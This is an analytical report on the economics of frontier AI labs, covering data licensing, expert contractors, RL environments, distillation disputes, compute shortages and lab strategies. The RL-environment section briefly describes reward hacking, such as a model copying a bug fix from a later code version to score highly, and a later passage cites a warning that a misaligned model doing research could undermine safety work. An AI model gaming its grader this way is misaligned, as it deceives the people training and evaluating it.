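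The largest open question is how the combined lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft will end. The Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026) reports that they were still pending in November. If OpenAI loses, archive owners can ask for higher license fees. If it wins, licenses will be worth paying for mainly when they give access to paywalled text.

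### Work to order by experts

A pre-trained model can continue a text fluently but may be poor at following instructions or doing a job. Labs improve it with worked examples and scores for its answers, and in difficult subjects they need specialists to supply both. A lawyer might write a question about a contract, an ideal answer and criteria for scoring the model's answers. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

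Labs find many of these people through vendors. One of the largest is Mercor, which started in 2023 as a recruiting software company. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and that about 91% of it came from model developers. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, so a lawyer who earns $400 an hour costs the lab around $600.

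Surge, a competitor, earned about $1.2 billion in 2024, according to All Global News' *Silicon Valley bets big on ‘environments’ to train AI agents*. Scale AI, Turing and Handshake sell similar services. Investors expect the market to keep growing. The valuation of AfterQuery, a newer vendor, rose from $300 million in April 2026 to a reported $3.2 billion in September, according to 硅谷101's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？* (2026).

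The main difficulty is quality. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI's newsletter, gathered views from 18 people at vendors and labs, who said experts were fairly easy to find but hard to supervise. One researcher worried about contractors using a chatbot to do the work. Mercor itself spends three times as much on AI inference as on salaries, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*.

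### Reinforcement learning environments

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts at a task. The model tries the task several times, a grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make successful strategies more likely. An RL environment is the simulated setting where this happens, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, a shopping site or a company's code. The grader is usually automatic. For example, if the task is to build a table of revenue by region, a program compares the model's table with a correct one.

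A task only helps if the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, because common training methods learn by comparing attempts. If the model succeeds with probability p on each attempt and makes n attempts, the chance of getting both successes and failures is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model solves a task 2% of the time, eight attempts will include both successes and failures only 15% of the time, while 64 attempts will include both 73% of the time. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. As the model improves, it stops learning from easy tasks, and the lab has to buy harder ones.

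Graders also need to withstand reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. A model asked to fix a bug might find the correct fix in a later version of the code. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (黄小艺 and 王兆洋, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding test, and that a check of 138 of its problems found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Faults like these are worse in training than in a test, because the model learns from them.

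Prices vary widely:

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Simple copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |

Barber and Denain collected these figures from their interviews and from SemiAnalysis. They also cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds environments, that a lab spends about $2,400 on compute for each task it trains on. A lab that buys a bad task for $200 can therefore waste twelve times the task's price on compute, which explains why labs will pay more for good tasks.

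Estimates of total spending are much less certain. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the venture capital firm Wing VC, put Anthropic's annual spending with coding and computer-use vendors in the tens of millions of dollars, growing three to five times into 2026. Even $90 million growing fivefold would reach only $450 million. Both figures could be right, since Anthropic could also spend on its own staff and on other subjects, but a discussed budget is weak evidence of actual spending.

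Specialized start-ups sell training environments, and so do Mercor, Surge and other companies that began by supplying human work. Labs also build their own, partly to avoid paying vendors' profit margins and partly to keep their plans secret.

### When a supplier belongs to a competitor

Labs care about secrecy because a data vendor knows what each customer is trying to teach its models. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for about $14.3 billion and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Google had planned to pay Scale about $200 million that year, according to Reuters, but moved to cut ties. OpenAI also stopped working with Scale. Both could turn to Scale's competitors. A lab can replace a data vendor far more easily than it can replace a cloud company that supplies a gigawatt of compute.

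Sharing a vendor carries risks even if no competitor owns it. Mercor suffered a cyberattack in March 2026 that exposed four terabytes of data, and Meta suspended its work with the company. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor also wants more business from Chinese developers and plans to open an office in Asia. The founders of two competitors, Scale and Micro1, have criticized Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients. Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that Mercor's chief executive denies helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. The critics would gain if Mercor lost business, but its products are non-exclusive, so one lab's competitors could indeed train their models on the same material.

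### Users' conversations and their right to refuse

According to The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), OpenAI trains on conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans unless the user opts out. By default, it doesn't train on data from business customers or from developers who connect their own software to its models through an API. Opting out doesn't affect data OpenAI has already used. Some users complained in September that the setting had turned back on by itself, though OpenAI says it respects users' choices.

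Anthropic used to train on consumer conversations only if users opted in. In August 2025 it switched to an opt-out system (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) told existing users to choose whether to allow training by October 8 to keep using Claude. For users who allow it, Anthropic keeps new chats and coding sessions for up to five years instead of 30 days. The change doesn't apply to business or API customers.

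Consumer AI products now commonly train on their users' data by default. AI Policy Log's *AI opt-out checker* looked at 27 AI tools in December 2026 and found that 15 do so, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Users receive no money for their data, although a free service is a form of compensation.

Labs also buy records from other companies' apps. According to 黄 and 王, a record of what one user did can sell in China for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a complete record of a piece of office work for around 10,000 yuan. One founder with a profitable app was tempted to sell after hearing what DeepSeek and others paid. Buyers have since become stricter, and some test whether a dataset improves a model before ordering more.

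Business customers are much harder to persuade, as Anthropic learned in 2026. In June it began keeping prompts and answers from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, even for companies whose contracts promised it would keep nothing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives safety as the reason. Some attackers send hundreds of slightly different requests, hoping one gets through, and a system that checks each request separately can miss the pattern.

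Anthropic didn't keep these records for training, but companies still objected. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that companies handle source code, clients' secrets and regulated financial data, and that many can't leave copies with a supplier. Mowshowitz linked this data retention problem to Anthropic's slower growth.

In November Anthropic made a concession on where its 30-day safety logs are stored. *Zero data retention with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is now in beta* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a system the company developed with more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100. Wells Fargo, for example, keeps the logs on systems it manages and encrypts them with its own keys, while Anthropic runs the software that looks for misuse. If large companies bargain this hard over safety logs, few are likely to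 let a lab train on their work.

### Data from models, and the dispute over distillation

Models can write practice problems, worked solutions and clearer versions of existing text. The lab's main expense for this is compute. A new model may learn the old one's mistakes, so the method works best when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. Labs can also save a model's successful attempts in RL environments and use them as examples for the next model.

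Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many prompts, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make smaller versions that are cheaper to run, but distilling a competitor's model is disputed.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). At Opus 5.5's late-2026 prices, an exchange with 1,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens costs 4.4 cents, so 16 million would cost about $700,000. The exchanges' true lengths are unknown, but this sum is tiny compared with what a leading lab spends to develop the abilities that distillation aims to copy.

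The complaints grew during the year. In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese companies of distilling American models (Moon 2026, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*). Later that month OpenAI accused Moonshot of the same thing (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation (Chen and Li 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

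The ministry is right that distillation is common. The American labs are also in an awkward position, because they defend their own training on other people's writing as fair use. Their better argument is about the fake accounts and broken terms of service, which have little to do with whether distillation is legitimate in general.

Nobody has shown how much the copied outputs helped, and the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's AI sector, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The six largest Chinese labs also spend about $500 million a year with American data vendors, according to a Forbes report cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). This spending suggests that distillation doesn't give them everything they need.

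### Data costs compared with the compute bill

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $108 million a day. The last column shows how many days of that bill each amount would cover.

| Data cost | Amount | Days of Anthropic's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's book settlement | $1.5 billion | 14 |
| OpenAI's data spending in 2025 (estimate by Sevilla and colleagues) | About $1 billion | 9 |
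| Anthropic's discussed budget for RL environments over a year | Over $1 billion | 9 or more |
| Mercor's revenue from all model developers, first half of 2026 | About $560 million | 5 |
| Six Chinese labs' yearly spending with US vendors | About $500 million | 5 |

The price of data does not seriously limit the richest labs. In 2025, OpenAI spent about 12% as much on data as on research compute. A smaller lab may find data much harder to afford, since a task that suits its model costs about the same whether the lab earns $100 million or $10 billion. Data could also become a serious expense for the richest labs if a court awarded damages near the legal maximum.

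Good data can be scarce even when a lab has plenty of money, because somebody has to check each task. The shortage may cause the lab to waste compute on poor tasks rather than spend heavily on data.

### Whether having more users gives a lasting advantage

Some people expect the leading labs to pull further ahead because they have the most users. Users produce data, the data improves the model, and the better model attracts more users. If this is true, a newcomer could not catch up, however much it spent on chips.

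The best evidence that user activity is useful for training comes from products where users' actions show whether the model succeeded. A programmer who accepts a suggested change, runs the tests and moves on has in effect graded the work. Barber and Denain mention that Cursor, a coding tool company, can turn its users' activity into training tasks. Ordinary conversations provide less information, because people often leave without saying whether the answer was right.

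Anthropic's history is evidence against the stronger claim that the number of conversations a lab has to train on decides which lab leads. Anthropic released Claude Code six months before it began training on consumer chats by default. OpenAI had far more consumers throughout, yet it lost its lead in business software when Anthropic overtook it in revenue. OpenAI regained ground in late 2026 with newer models and lower prices.

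Records of long, valuable work inside companies would help labs most as training data, but they are also the hardest to get because the default terms don't let labs train on business customers' data. A leading lab's competitors can buy similar records from app makers, pay experts to recreate the work, or distill the leader's model by training on its outputs.

A lab learns from its customers even without training on their data. For example, it sees which tasks they pay for and where the product fails. That helps it choose what to build next and probably gives it a head start of some months. The advantage could last longer if companies start letting labs train on records of their agents' work and its results, but Wells Fargo and others have just negotiated to keep such records to themselves.

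## How funding and compute shape the strategies of American labs

The richest labs can buy nearly all the data they want, but they still run short of capital or compute, and which one runs short first differs from lab to lab. In 2026, OpenAI was testing advertisements while Anthropic was renting a competitor's data center, although the two sell similar models to many of the same businesses. A shortage is a good explanation for such a choice if the choice came after the shortage and eased it. Executives' explanations also help, but a company about to sell shares has an incentive to make every decision sound planned.

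### OpenAI's need for capital

OpenAI orders compute well ahead of its sales, so investors have to cover the difference. Close to half of the $34 billion it spent in 2025 went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier, according to Cape Fear Advisors. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80% more than it forecast at the start of the year, and another $40 billion in 2027. The article also reports that OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion.

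OpenAI isn't about to run out of money. The $122 billion that investors promised in March is more than it is expected to burn over both years, though part of that money is conditional. But OpenAI will need investors again before it has to pay for its larger orders, and its annualized revenue has stopped growing for now. In December its executives told staff to treat revenue as their "North Star" ahead of the planned stock market listing, according to a Bloomberg story cited in *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It’s Not More Users* (Yildirim, 2026).

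OpenAI is seeking that revenue from many sources. ChatGPT passed 100 million paying users in December. The company has also expanded its partnerships with Amazon's cloud business and Salesforce, and Huxiu reports that it reversed a decision to stop supplying models to Cursor, whose coding tool competes with OpenAI's. A lab with more cash could more easily have refused to supply a competitor.

Advertising is the clearest sign of financial pressure. In May 2024 Altman called ads a "last resort" for OpenAI, and less than two years later the company was testing them. Annualized ad revenue has since risen from $2 billion to $3 billion, about 6% of OpenAI's total. A full year at that rate would pay for 24 days of the 2026 cash burn, but it would cover three-quarters of what Sevilla and colleagues estimate OpenAI spent serving free users in 2025. Ads therefore make the free version of ChatGPT easier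 to keep, but they don't come close to paying for OpenAI's data centers.

The need for capital explains this search for revenue better than it explains the wide range of products. A company short of money can also drop products that lose money, as OpenAI did in March 2026 when it announced the end of Sora, its video app.

### Anthropic's shortage of compute

Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in the middle of 2026, but it had been rationing its product because it lacked chips. In May, Amodei told a developer conference that the company had planned to grow about tenfold that year and was instead growing at a pace that would make it 80 times as big, according to a *New York Times* report quoted by Parekh. At the same conference, Anthropic announced that it would get more chips by renting SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center and that it was raising usage limits for some Claude Code subscribers.

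A lab with a fixed number of chips earns most by serving the customers who pay most for each unit of compute. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in nearly $7 for every dollar it spent on serving customers. OpenAI took in about $1.50 per dollar in 2025, largely because many of its users pay nothing. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and Anthropic counts sales through cloud companies in full, but neither difference is large enough to explain the gap. Anthropic had little reason to use scarce chips to attract a large free audience.

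But Anthropic began focusing on business customers well before the shortage of 2026, so the shortage can't be why it first chose them. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* credits the company's lead largely to this early focus. ChatGPT had also won most consumers by the time Anthropic released Claude in 2023, so selling to businesses may have been the best opportunity left.

Compute has affected Anthropic's choice of suppliers more directly. Anthropic added AMD's GPUs in 2026, and Claude now runs on four families of chips. In a video for investors transcribed by Willison (2026), co-founder Tom Brown said that adding a new kind of chip used to take dozens of engineers several months, but that Anthropic's Mythos model got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days with almost no human help. Anthropic presents its experience with different chips as an advantage that took years to build.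 But if a model can now do most of that work in three days, competitors with good coding models should be able to catch up much faster.

Although Anthropic can move work away from a supplier, the three largest cloud companies can also put their capacity to other uses. In its S-1, Anthropic warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn how its business works from its orders, according to Forlini.

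This is one reason for Anthropic Direct, the company's first move toward equipping data centers itself. Leasing its own machines makes Anthropic less dependent on renting computing power from cloud companies, but it still depends on Google's chip designs, because the machines it leases through Broadcom are Google TPUs.

### Google DeepMind's competition for its parent's chips

Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly three times what OpenAI rented. Yet Epoch AI could not tell whether Google DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI, because DeepMind has to share Google's compute with other users.

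About 4 million of Google's 5 million chips were probably running by then. Google says roughly half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, which rents chips to outsiders and serves Gemini to businesses. DeepMind shares the other half with Google's internal systems, such as those that recommend videos and choose ads. Epoch AI's later median estimate of 1.58 million chips for DeepMind would be about 40% of those in operation.

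Google Cloud's customers include Anthropic, so Alphabet rents a competitor chips that DeepMind could use. This can make financial sense for Alphabet. Suppose a gigawatt of capacity costs Google $8.5 billion a year and rents for $12.5 billion, the middle of Dylan Patel's range. Google would make $4 billion a year by renting it out, and if the customer is Anthropic, Google's stake in the company may also gain value. For DeepMind to be a better use of the same gigawatt, it would have to create at least $12.5 billion a year of value for Alphabet. It could do that by protecting Google's search business from ChatGPT, but nobody can measure that value in advance, while the rent is set by contract.

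DeepMind's position within Alphabet explains why it can pursue long research projects without a funding round, and why its models have to work in products as large as search. There is little evidence for more specific claims, because Alphabet doesn't publish its internal disputes over chips. An outsider can't, for example, identify a DeepMind project that Google delayed because Anthropic or the search division needed the capacity.

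### Meta's advertising profits and its open models

Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a tenth of the world's total. Outside estimates suggest that in mid-2025 about half of its AI compute went to frontier research and half to recommender systems, which choose what people see on Instagram and Facebook. These systems are also large AI models, and they bring in the advertising money that pays for everything else, so moving chips away from them means losing advertising revenue. In late 2025 Meta also began renting compute from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

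For years Meta gave away the weights of its Llama models. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in a July 2024 letter that this was easier for Meta than for its competitors because "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". A free model cost Meta no sales, and it could weaken companies that did sell access. Outside developers also improved the software around Llama without Meta having to pay them.

A year later, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", citing safety. Money may also have mattered. Llama 4 had disappointed developers that spring, and Meta had begun to spend far more on research. An expensive model is harder to give away, particularly to competitors who can build on it. But advertising paid for Meta's models both when it embraced open weights and when it retreated from them, so its source of funding can't explain the change by itself.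 The retreat is also incomplete, since Meta published Muse Spark Open in October 2026.

In 2025, Meta had more chips and cash than Anthropic but worse models. Its main problem seems to have been a shortage of people who knew how to make better ones. Epoch AI recounts that Zuckerberg recruited them with enormous pay packages and a promise of "industry-leading levels of compute". Researchers want chips to work with, so having plenty of compute also helps a lab hire.

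### SpaceX's spare chips

SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI, had more compute than it could use, the opposite of Anthropic's problem. It had built two of the largest data centers in the world, but its Grok models didn't bring in enough business to fill them.

Colossus 1 reportedly ran at 11% utilization while training Grok, compared with 40% or more at other labs, according to Parekh. Utilization here is the calculations a model needs as a share of the most the chips could do in theory, so even a busy data center never gets near 100%. At 11%, the chips may have spent much of their time waiting for data from one another, which fits reports that SpaceX had trouble linking Colossus 1 to its other sites.

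If Anthropic could reach 40% in the same building, it would get 3.6 times as much useful work from the same chips. Colossus 1 would then be worth more to Anthropic than to SpaceX, so both companies could gain from a deal. The timing also suited SpaceX, because the price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30% that year. Epoch AI put the original rent at up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic had spent on compute in all of 2025.

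SpaceX kept developing its own models. It planned to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, twice the AI division's total at the end of 2025. It also made a $60 billion deal with Cursor, which had the large base of paying programmers that Grok lacked. Musk had publicly attacked Anthropic a few months before SpaceX began renting it computing capacity, but money seems to have mattered more than the quarrel.

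### Safe Superintelligence and research without revenue

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has no products for sale. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, and planned for its first product to be a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. Without customers to serve, SSI can use all its chips for research, but its only funding comes from investors.

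In November 2025 Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel that SSI had raised $3 billion and that its gap in research compute with larger labs was smaller than it looked, because those labs use so much of their compute for inference. Inference did take about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025, but the other half was $8.3 billion, nearly three times the total SSI had raised.

If SSI spent $1 billion a year, its $3 billion would last three years. If it spent $1 billion in the first year and then tripled its spending, as OpenAI has been doing, it would run out of money after a year and eight months. A lab without revenue can't keep up with the larger labs' growth for long unless investors keep giving it much more money.

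A smaller lab without a product can look for an idea that doesn't take much compute to test. Larger labs spend most of their research compute on experiments, and a lab pursuing one idea can skip many of those. If the idea is wrong, the smaller lab has no product to fall back on and no customer feedback that might reveal the mistake.

SSI also depends heavily on a few people, because investors had little besides the founders' reputations to judge it by. In 2025 Meta tried to buy the company and then hired its chief executive, Gross. Sutskever replaced him.

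### Choosing between researchers and customers

When chips are short, most labs have to make either their researchers or their customers wait. OpenAI acknowledged this in February 2025 when it released GPT-4.5, a very large model. Altman said the company was out of GPUs, so subscribers to the $200 plan got the model first and those on the $20 plan had to wait. OpenAI also warned developers that it might withdraw the model from its API "as we balance supporting current capabilities with building future models". It did so that July and suggested a cheaper model.

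When compute is short, researchers sometimes have to wait for it. When ChatGPT's image generator became a craze in March 2025, OpenAI limited how many pictures people could make, and Altman later said that it had borrowed compute from research to meet demand. In August he told reporters that OpenAI had better models that it could not offer because it lacked the capacity. He also published the order in which OpenAI would prioritize demand for compute in the months after GPT-5's release: paying ChatGPT users first, then existing API customers up to the capacity already promised to them, then free users and finally new API demand.

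A lab can also save compute by giving people a smaller model. ChatGPT switched free users to a "mini" version of GPT-5 once they reached a usage limit, and in December 2025 Google made Gemini 3 Flash, its smaller and faster model, the default in the Gemini app. The GPT-5 limit is good evidence of rationing, but Google's choice is weaker evidence because most people asking a simple question would rather have a quick answer.

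The problem remained in the autumn of 2026. Albergotti (2026) argued in *OpenAI's new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck* that always-on assistants would be costly for OpenAI to offer.

A lab may restrict a release for reasons other than scarce chips. Anthropic held back Mythos from wide release and used it with partners to find and fix security flaws, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. Anthropic gave security as its reason, though a lack of capacity may have made the decision easier because Mythos is expensive to run.

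#### Why OpenAI closed Sora

Sora was the most visible product to lose its compute. The app reached the top of Apple's App Store soon after its launch in September 2025. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut Sora down. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* lists the closing dates as April 26 for the app and September 24 for the API.

OpenAI told CNN that it had to make trade-offs on products with high compute costs. It told Information Age that it wanted to keep its compute for "the highest-value uses", naming AI agents and its pursuit of AGI. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora used a significant amount of compute when all the frontier labs were short of it.

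Sacra's *Why Sora failed* estimates that each ten-second clip took about 40 minutes of GPU time and cost $1.30, and that OpenAI was spending $15 million a day on video. At that price, users would have had to make 11.5 million clips a day to account for the spending. Sacra also puts the app's monthly users at only about 5 million, so each would have had to make more than two clips every day. Usage might have been that high in the first weeks, but probably not in the months that followed.

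Sevilla and colleagues assumed a much lower number, 330 million clips in 2025, or about 3.6 million a day after the launch. Even that many clips, at 40 minutes of GPU time each, would have kept roughly 100,000 GPUs running around the clock. If each GPU was about as fast as an H100, the app, which earned very little, would have used around 6% of the compute OpenAI had at the end of the year.

The closure has other good explanations. Monthly downloads fell from about 3.3 million in November to about 1 million in February, and copyright holders had complained about the videos from the start. Creative Bloq's *What does OpenAI's Sora shutdown mean for the future of AI video?* points to pressure from investors and preparations for a stock market listing. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had said the company needed to be "ready to be a public company".

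OpenAI probably closed Sora because of both scarce compute and the app's falling popularity. It might have kept an unpopular app if it had chips to spare, and it would surely have found chips for a popular app that made money. The research behind Sora continued after the closure, with the team working on simulating the physical world for robots.

#### What Anthropic's choice implies about research

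In 2026 Anthropic had to limit its customers' usage, even though serving them took only about 27% of its compute and infrastructure spending in the first half of the year. Most of the rest went to research. Moving $500 million of compute from research to customers would have added about $3.4 billion of revenue, if those customers had paid at the average rate.

That is an upper limit, because the customers it turned away may have been less profitable than average and some research chips are hard to use for inference. But Anthropic then rented short-term capacity at a high price and kept most of its own compute for research, so its managers must have thought the research was worth at least that premium. They expected much of the value to come from models that can do research themselves.

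### Automated research as a financial bet

Labs already use models to write code and run experiments. They hope that models will eventually design and train their own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this last step "closing the loop". Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1 as putting recursive self-improvement at the core of the company's business plan and treating it as necessary to compete.

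The financial argument starts with compute multipliers, Tom Brown's term for discoveries that let a lab do the same training with fewer chips. With a fourfold multiplier, a model that once took 100 units of compute takes 25. Multipliers also combine, so two fourfold discoveries would cut the 100 units to about 6 if both keep their full effect when used together.

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly $40 billion a year on compute, probably more than half of it on research. A discovery that doubled the value of all its research compute would therefore be worth at least $20 billion a year in chips that Anthropic wouldn't have to buy, finance or wait for. A lab that can't get enough memory chips until 2028 has a strong reason to look for such discoveries and to use models in the search.

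In the terms of Amodei's argument about profitable models, multipliers slow the growth in development costs from one model to the next. A multiplier gives a lab a financial advantage only while its rivals don't have it, because if every lab finds the same one, competition will force them to pass the savings on to customers or spend them on larger models.

Automating research gives a lab more reason to buy chips. According to an Anthropic post described by Fortune (2026), Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged by June 2026, and the company's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Suppose, very generously, that eight times the code means eight times the research labor. In Greenblatt's formula, where progress depends on labor to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45, research would go 8^0.55 ≈ 3.1 times as fast. To go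 eight times as fast, the lab would also need eight times the compute. Each extra chip would add 3.1 times as much progress as before. This fits Anthropic's behavior, since it was signing very large compute contracts while Claude took over more of its coding.

Researchers' use of AI models still costs far less than their pay. Willison reproduces an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's use rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. At that rate, a year of 250 working days would cost $150,000.

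In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and more investment by the organization.

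The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains at the end of November. Both accounts could be true if advances are getting harder to find and AI's help keeps the trend steady. But the October account deserves more weight because DeepMind based it on measurements, whereas Kavukcuoglu was speaking in an interview.

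So Anthropic is betting on something that its best-funded competitor could not clearly detect in its own results a few weeks before Anthropic's listing. The bet could still be sensible, because the first lab to fully automate research might gain a lead that rivals could not close with any amount of capital. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, puts the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Many of Anthropic's compute contracts run well into the 2030s, so the company will owe money on them for years even if that does not happen.

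Anthropic also tells investors in its S-1 that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", and that a misaligned model could undermine that work (quoted in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Such a fault could pass into the next model and damage the product that is supposed to pay for the chips.

### Founders' beliefs, talent and luck

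Anthropic's founders might have focused on automating AI research even with unlimited chips. They have said for years that very powerful AI is coming soon, and anyone who believes that would want to build a model that can build its successor. Their beliefs therefore explain this choice at least as well as the company's finances do.

They also have the power to act on those beliefs. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and the charter requires Anthropic to balance profit against the public benefit. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the models. A company that cared only about revenue would have been more likely to compromise.

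In other cases, though, money has outweighed belief. Altman came to accept ads, which he had once called a last resort, and Musk rented chips to a company he had attacked. Both men stated an opinion, then acted against it after the cost of sticking to it rose. With only six companies to study, this sequence is about the best available test of whether money changed their decisions.

Talent explains much of the difference between labs that money and compute do not. Meta had plenty of both but fell behind. Colossus 1 was reportedly doing about a quarter of the useful work other labs would have expected from it, so a lab that lacks the right engineers can appear to lack chips. Talent also explains why investors gave SSI $3 billion when it had nothing to sell.

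Luck also played a part. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a research preview and did not expect it to become one of the most popular products in the world. That popularity brought a huge free audience, the inference bill for serving it, and eventually ads. Anthropic's compute shortage was partly an accident, because it had ordered compute for tenfold growth and sales grew faster. If sales had grown only tenfold, it might never have needed SpaceX's chips.

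The evidence that funding and compute shape the labs' strategies is strongest for individual decisions made soon after a shortage, such as Anthropic's deal with SpaceX. It is weaker for what kind of company each lab became, because much of that depended on its founders and early luck, before the current shortages began.

| Developer | What it lacks most | Choice this helps explain | Evidence for the link | Best rival explanation |
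|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Capital to pay for compute before sales catch up | Ads, repeated fundraising, a search for revenue from many products | Strong for ads and fundraising, weaker for the wide range of products | ChatGPT's unexpected success with consumers |
| Anthropic | Compute | Usage limits, renting from SpaceX, four kinds of chip, Anthropic Direct | Strong for the SpaceX deal, weak for the original focus on businesses | Founders' beliefs, and ChatGPT's early hold on consumers |
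| Google DeepMind | A larger share of Alphabet's chips | Long-term research without fundraising, models built to work in search | Weak, because Alphabet doesn't disclose how it divides its chips | Google's long history of AI research |
| Meta | Researchers who can build leading models | Very high pay, large compute purchases, changing policy on open weights | Good for hiring, weak for open weights | Zuckerberg's control and changing views |
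| SpaceX | Paying demand for its own models | Renting data centers to Anthropic, the Cursor deal | Strong | Technical trouble in linking Colossus 1 to other sites |
| Safe Superintelligence | Revenue, and so compute on the largest scale | A small team that looks for ideas it can test cheaply | Moderate, mostly Sutskever's own account | Sutskever's belief that new ideas matter more than scale |

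## How Chinese labs work with fewer chips and less revenue

Chinese labs are short of both capital and compute, while OpenAI is short of capital and Anthropic is short of compute. In September 2026, Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* estimated that China's spending on AI infrastructure would double that year to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), while investment in American data centers would reach about $800 billion. Construction is cheaper in China, according to a Moody's analysis covered by Caixin Global (2026), so the gap in physical infrastructure is somewhat smaller than the gap in spending.

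### Who pays for the models

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent fund their models from older businesses: online shopping and cloud computing at Alibaba, video apps at ByteDance (the company behind TikTok), and games and messaging at Tencent. The spending now strains those businesses. Alibaba, Tencent and the search company Baidu had a combined free cash flow of 170 billion yuan in 2025 and −16 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to Rhodium Group. Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* reports that Alibaba's capital expenditure rose 75% from a year earlier in the second quarter while its net profit fell 75%, and that it later sold about $10.2 billion of new shares. American hyperscalers have filled similar gaps mainly with bonds, but Chinese companies rely on share sales and bank loans.

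DeepSeek no longer relies on hedge fund money alone. Caixin Global (2026) reported in May that China's state chip investment fund had been invited to join DeepSeek's funding round. By September, DeepSeek had a reported valuation of $74 billion and was preparing to list in Shanghai, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026). It was also about to appoint its first chief financial officer.

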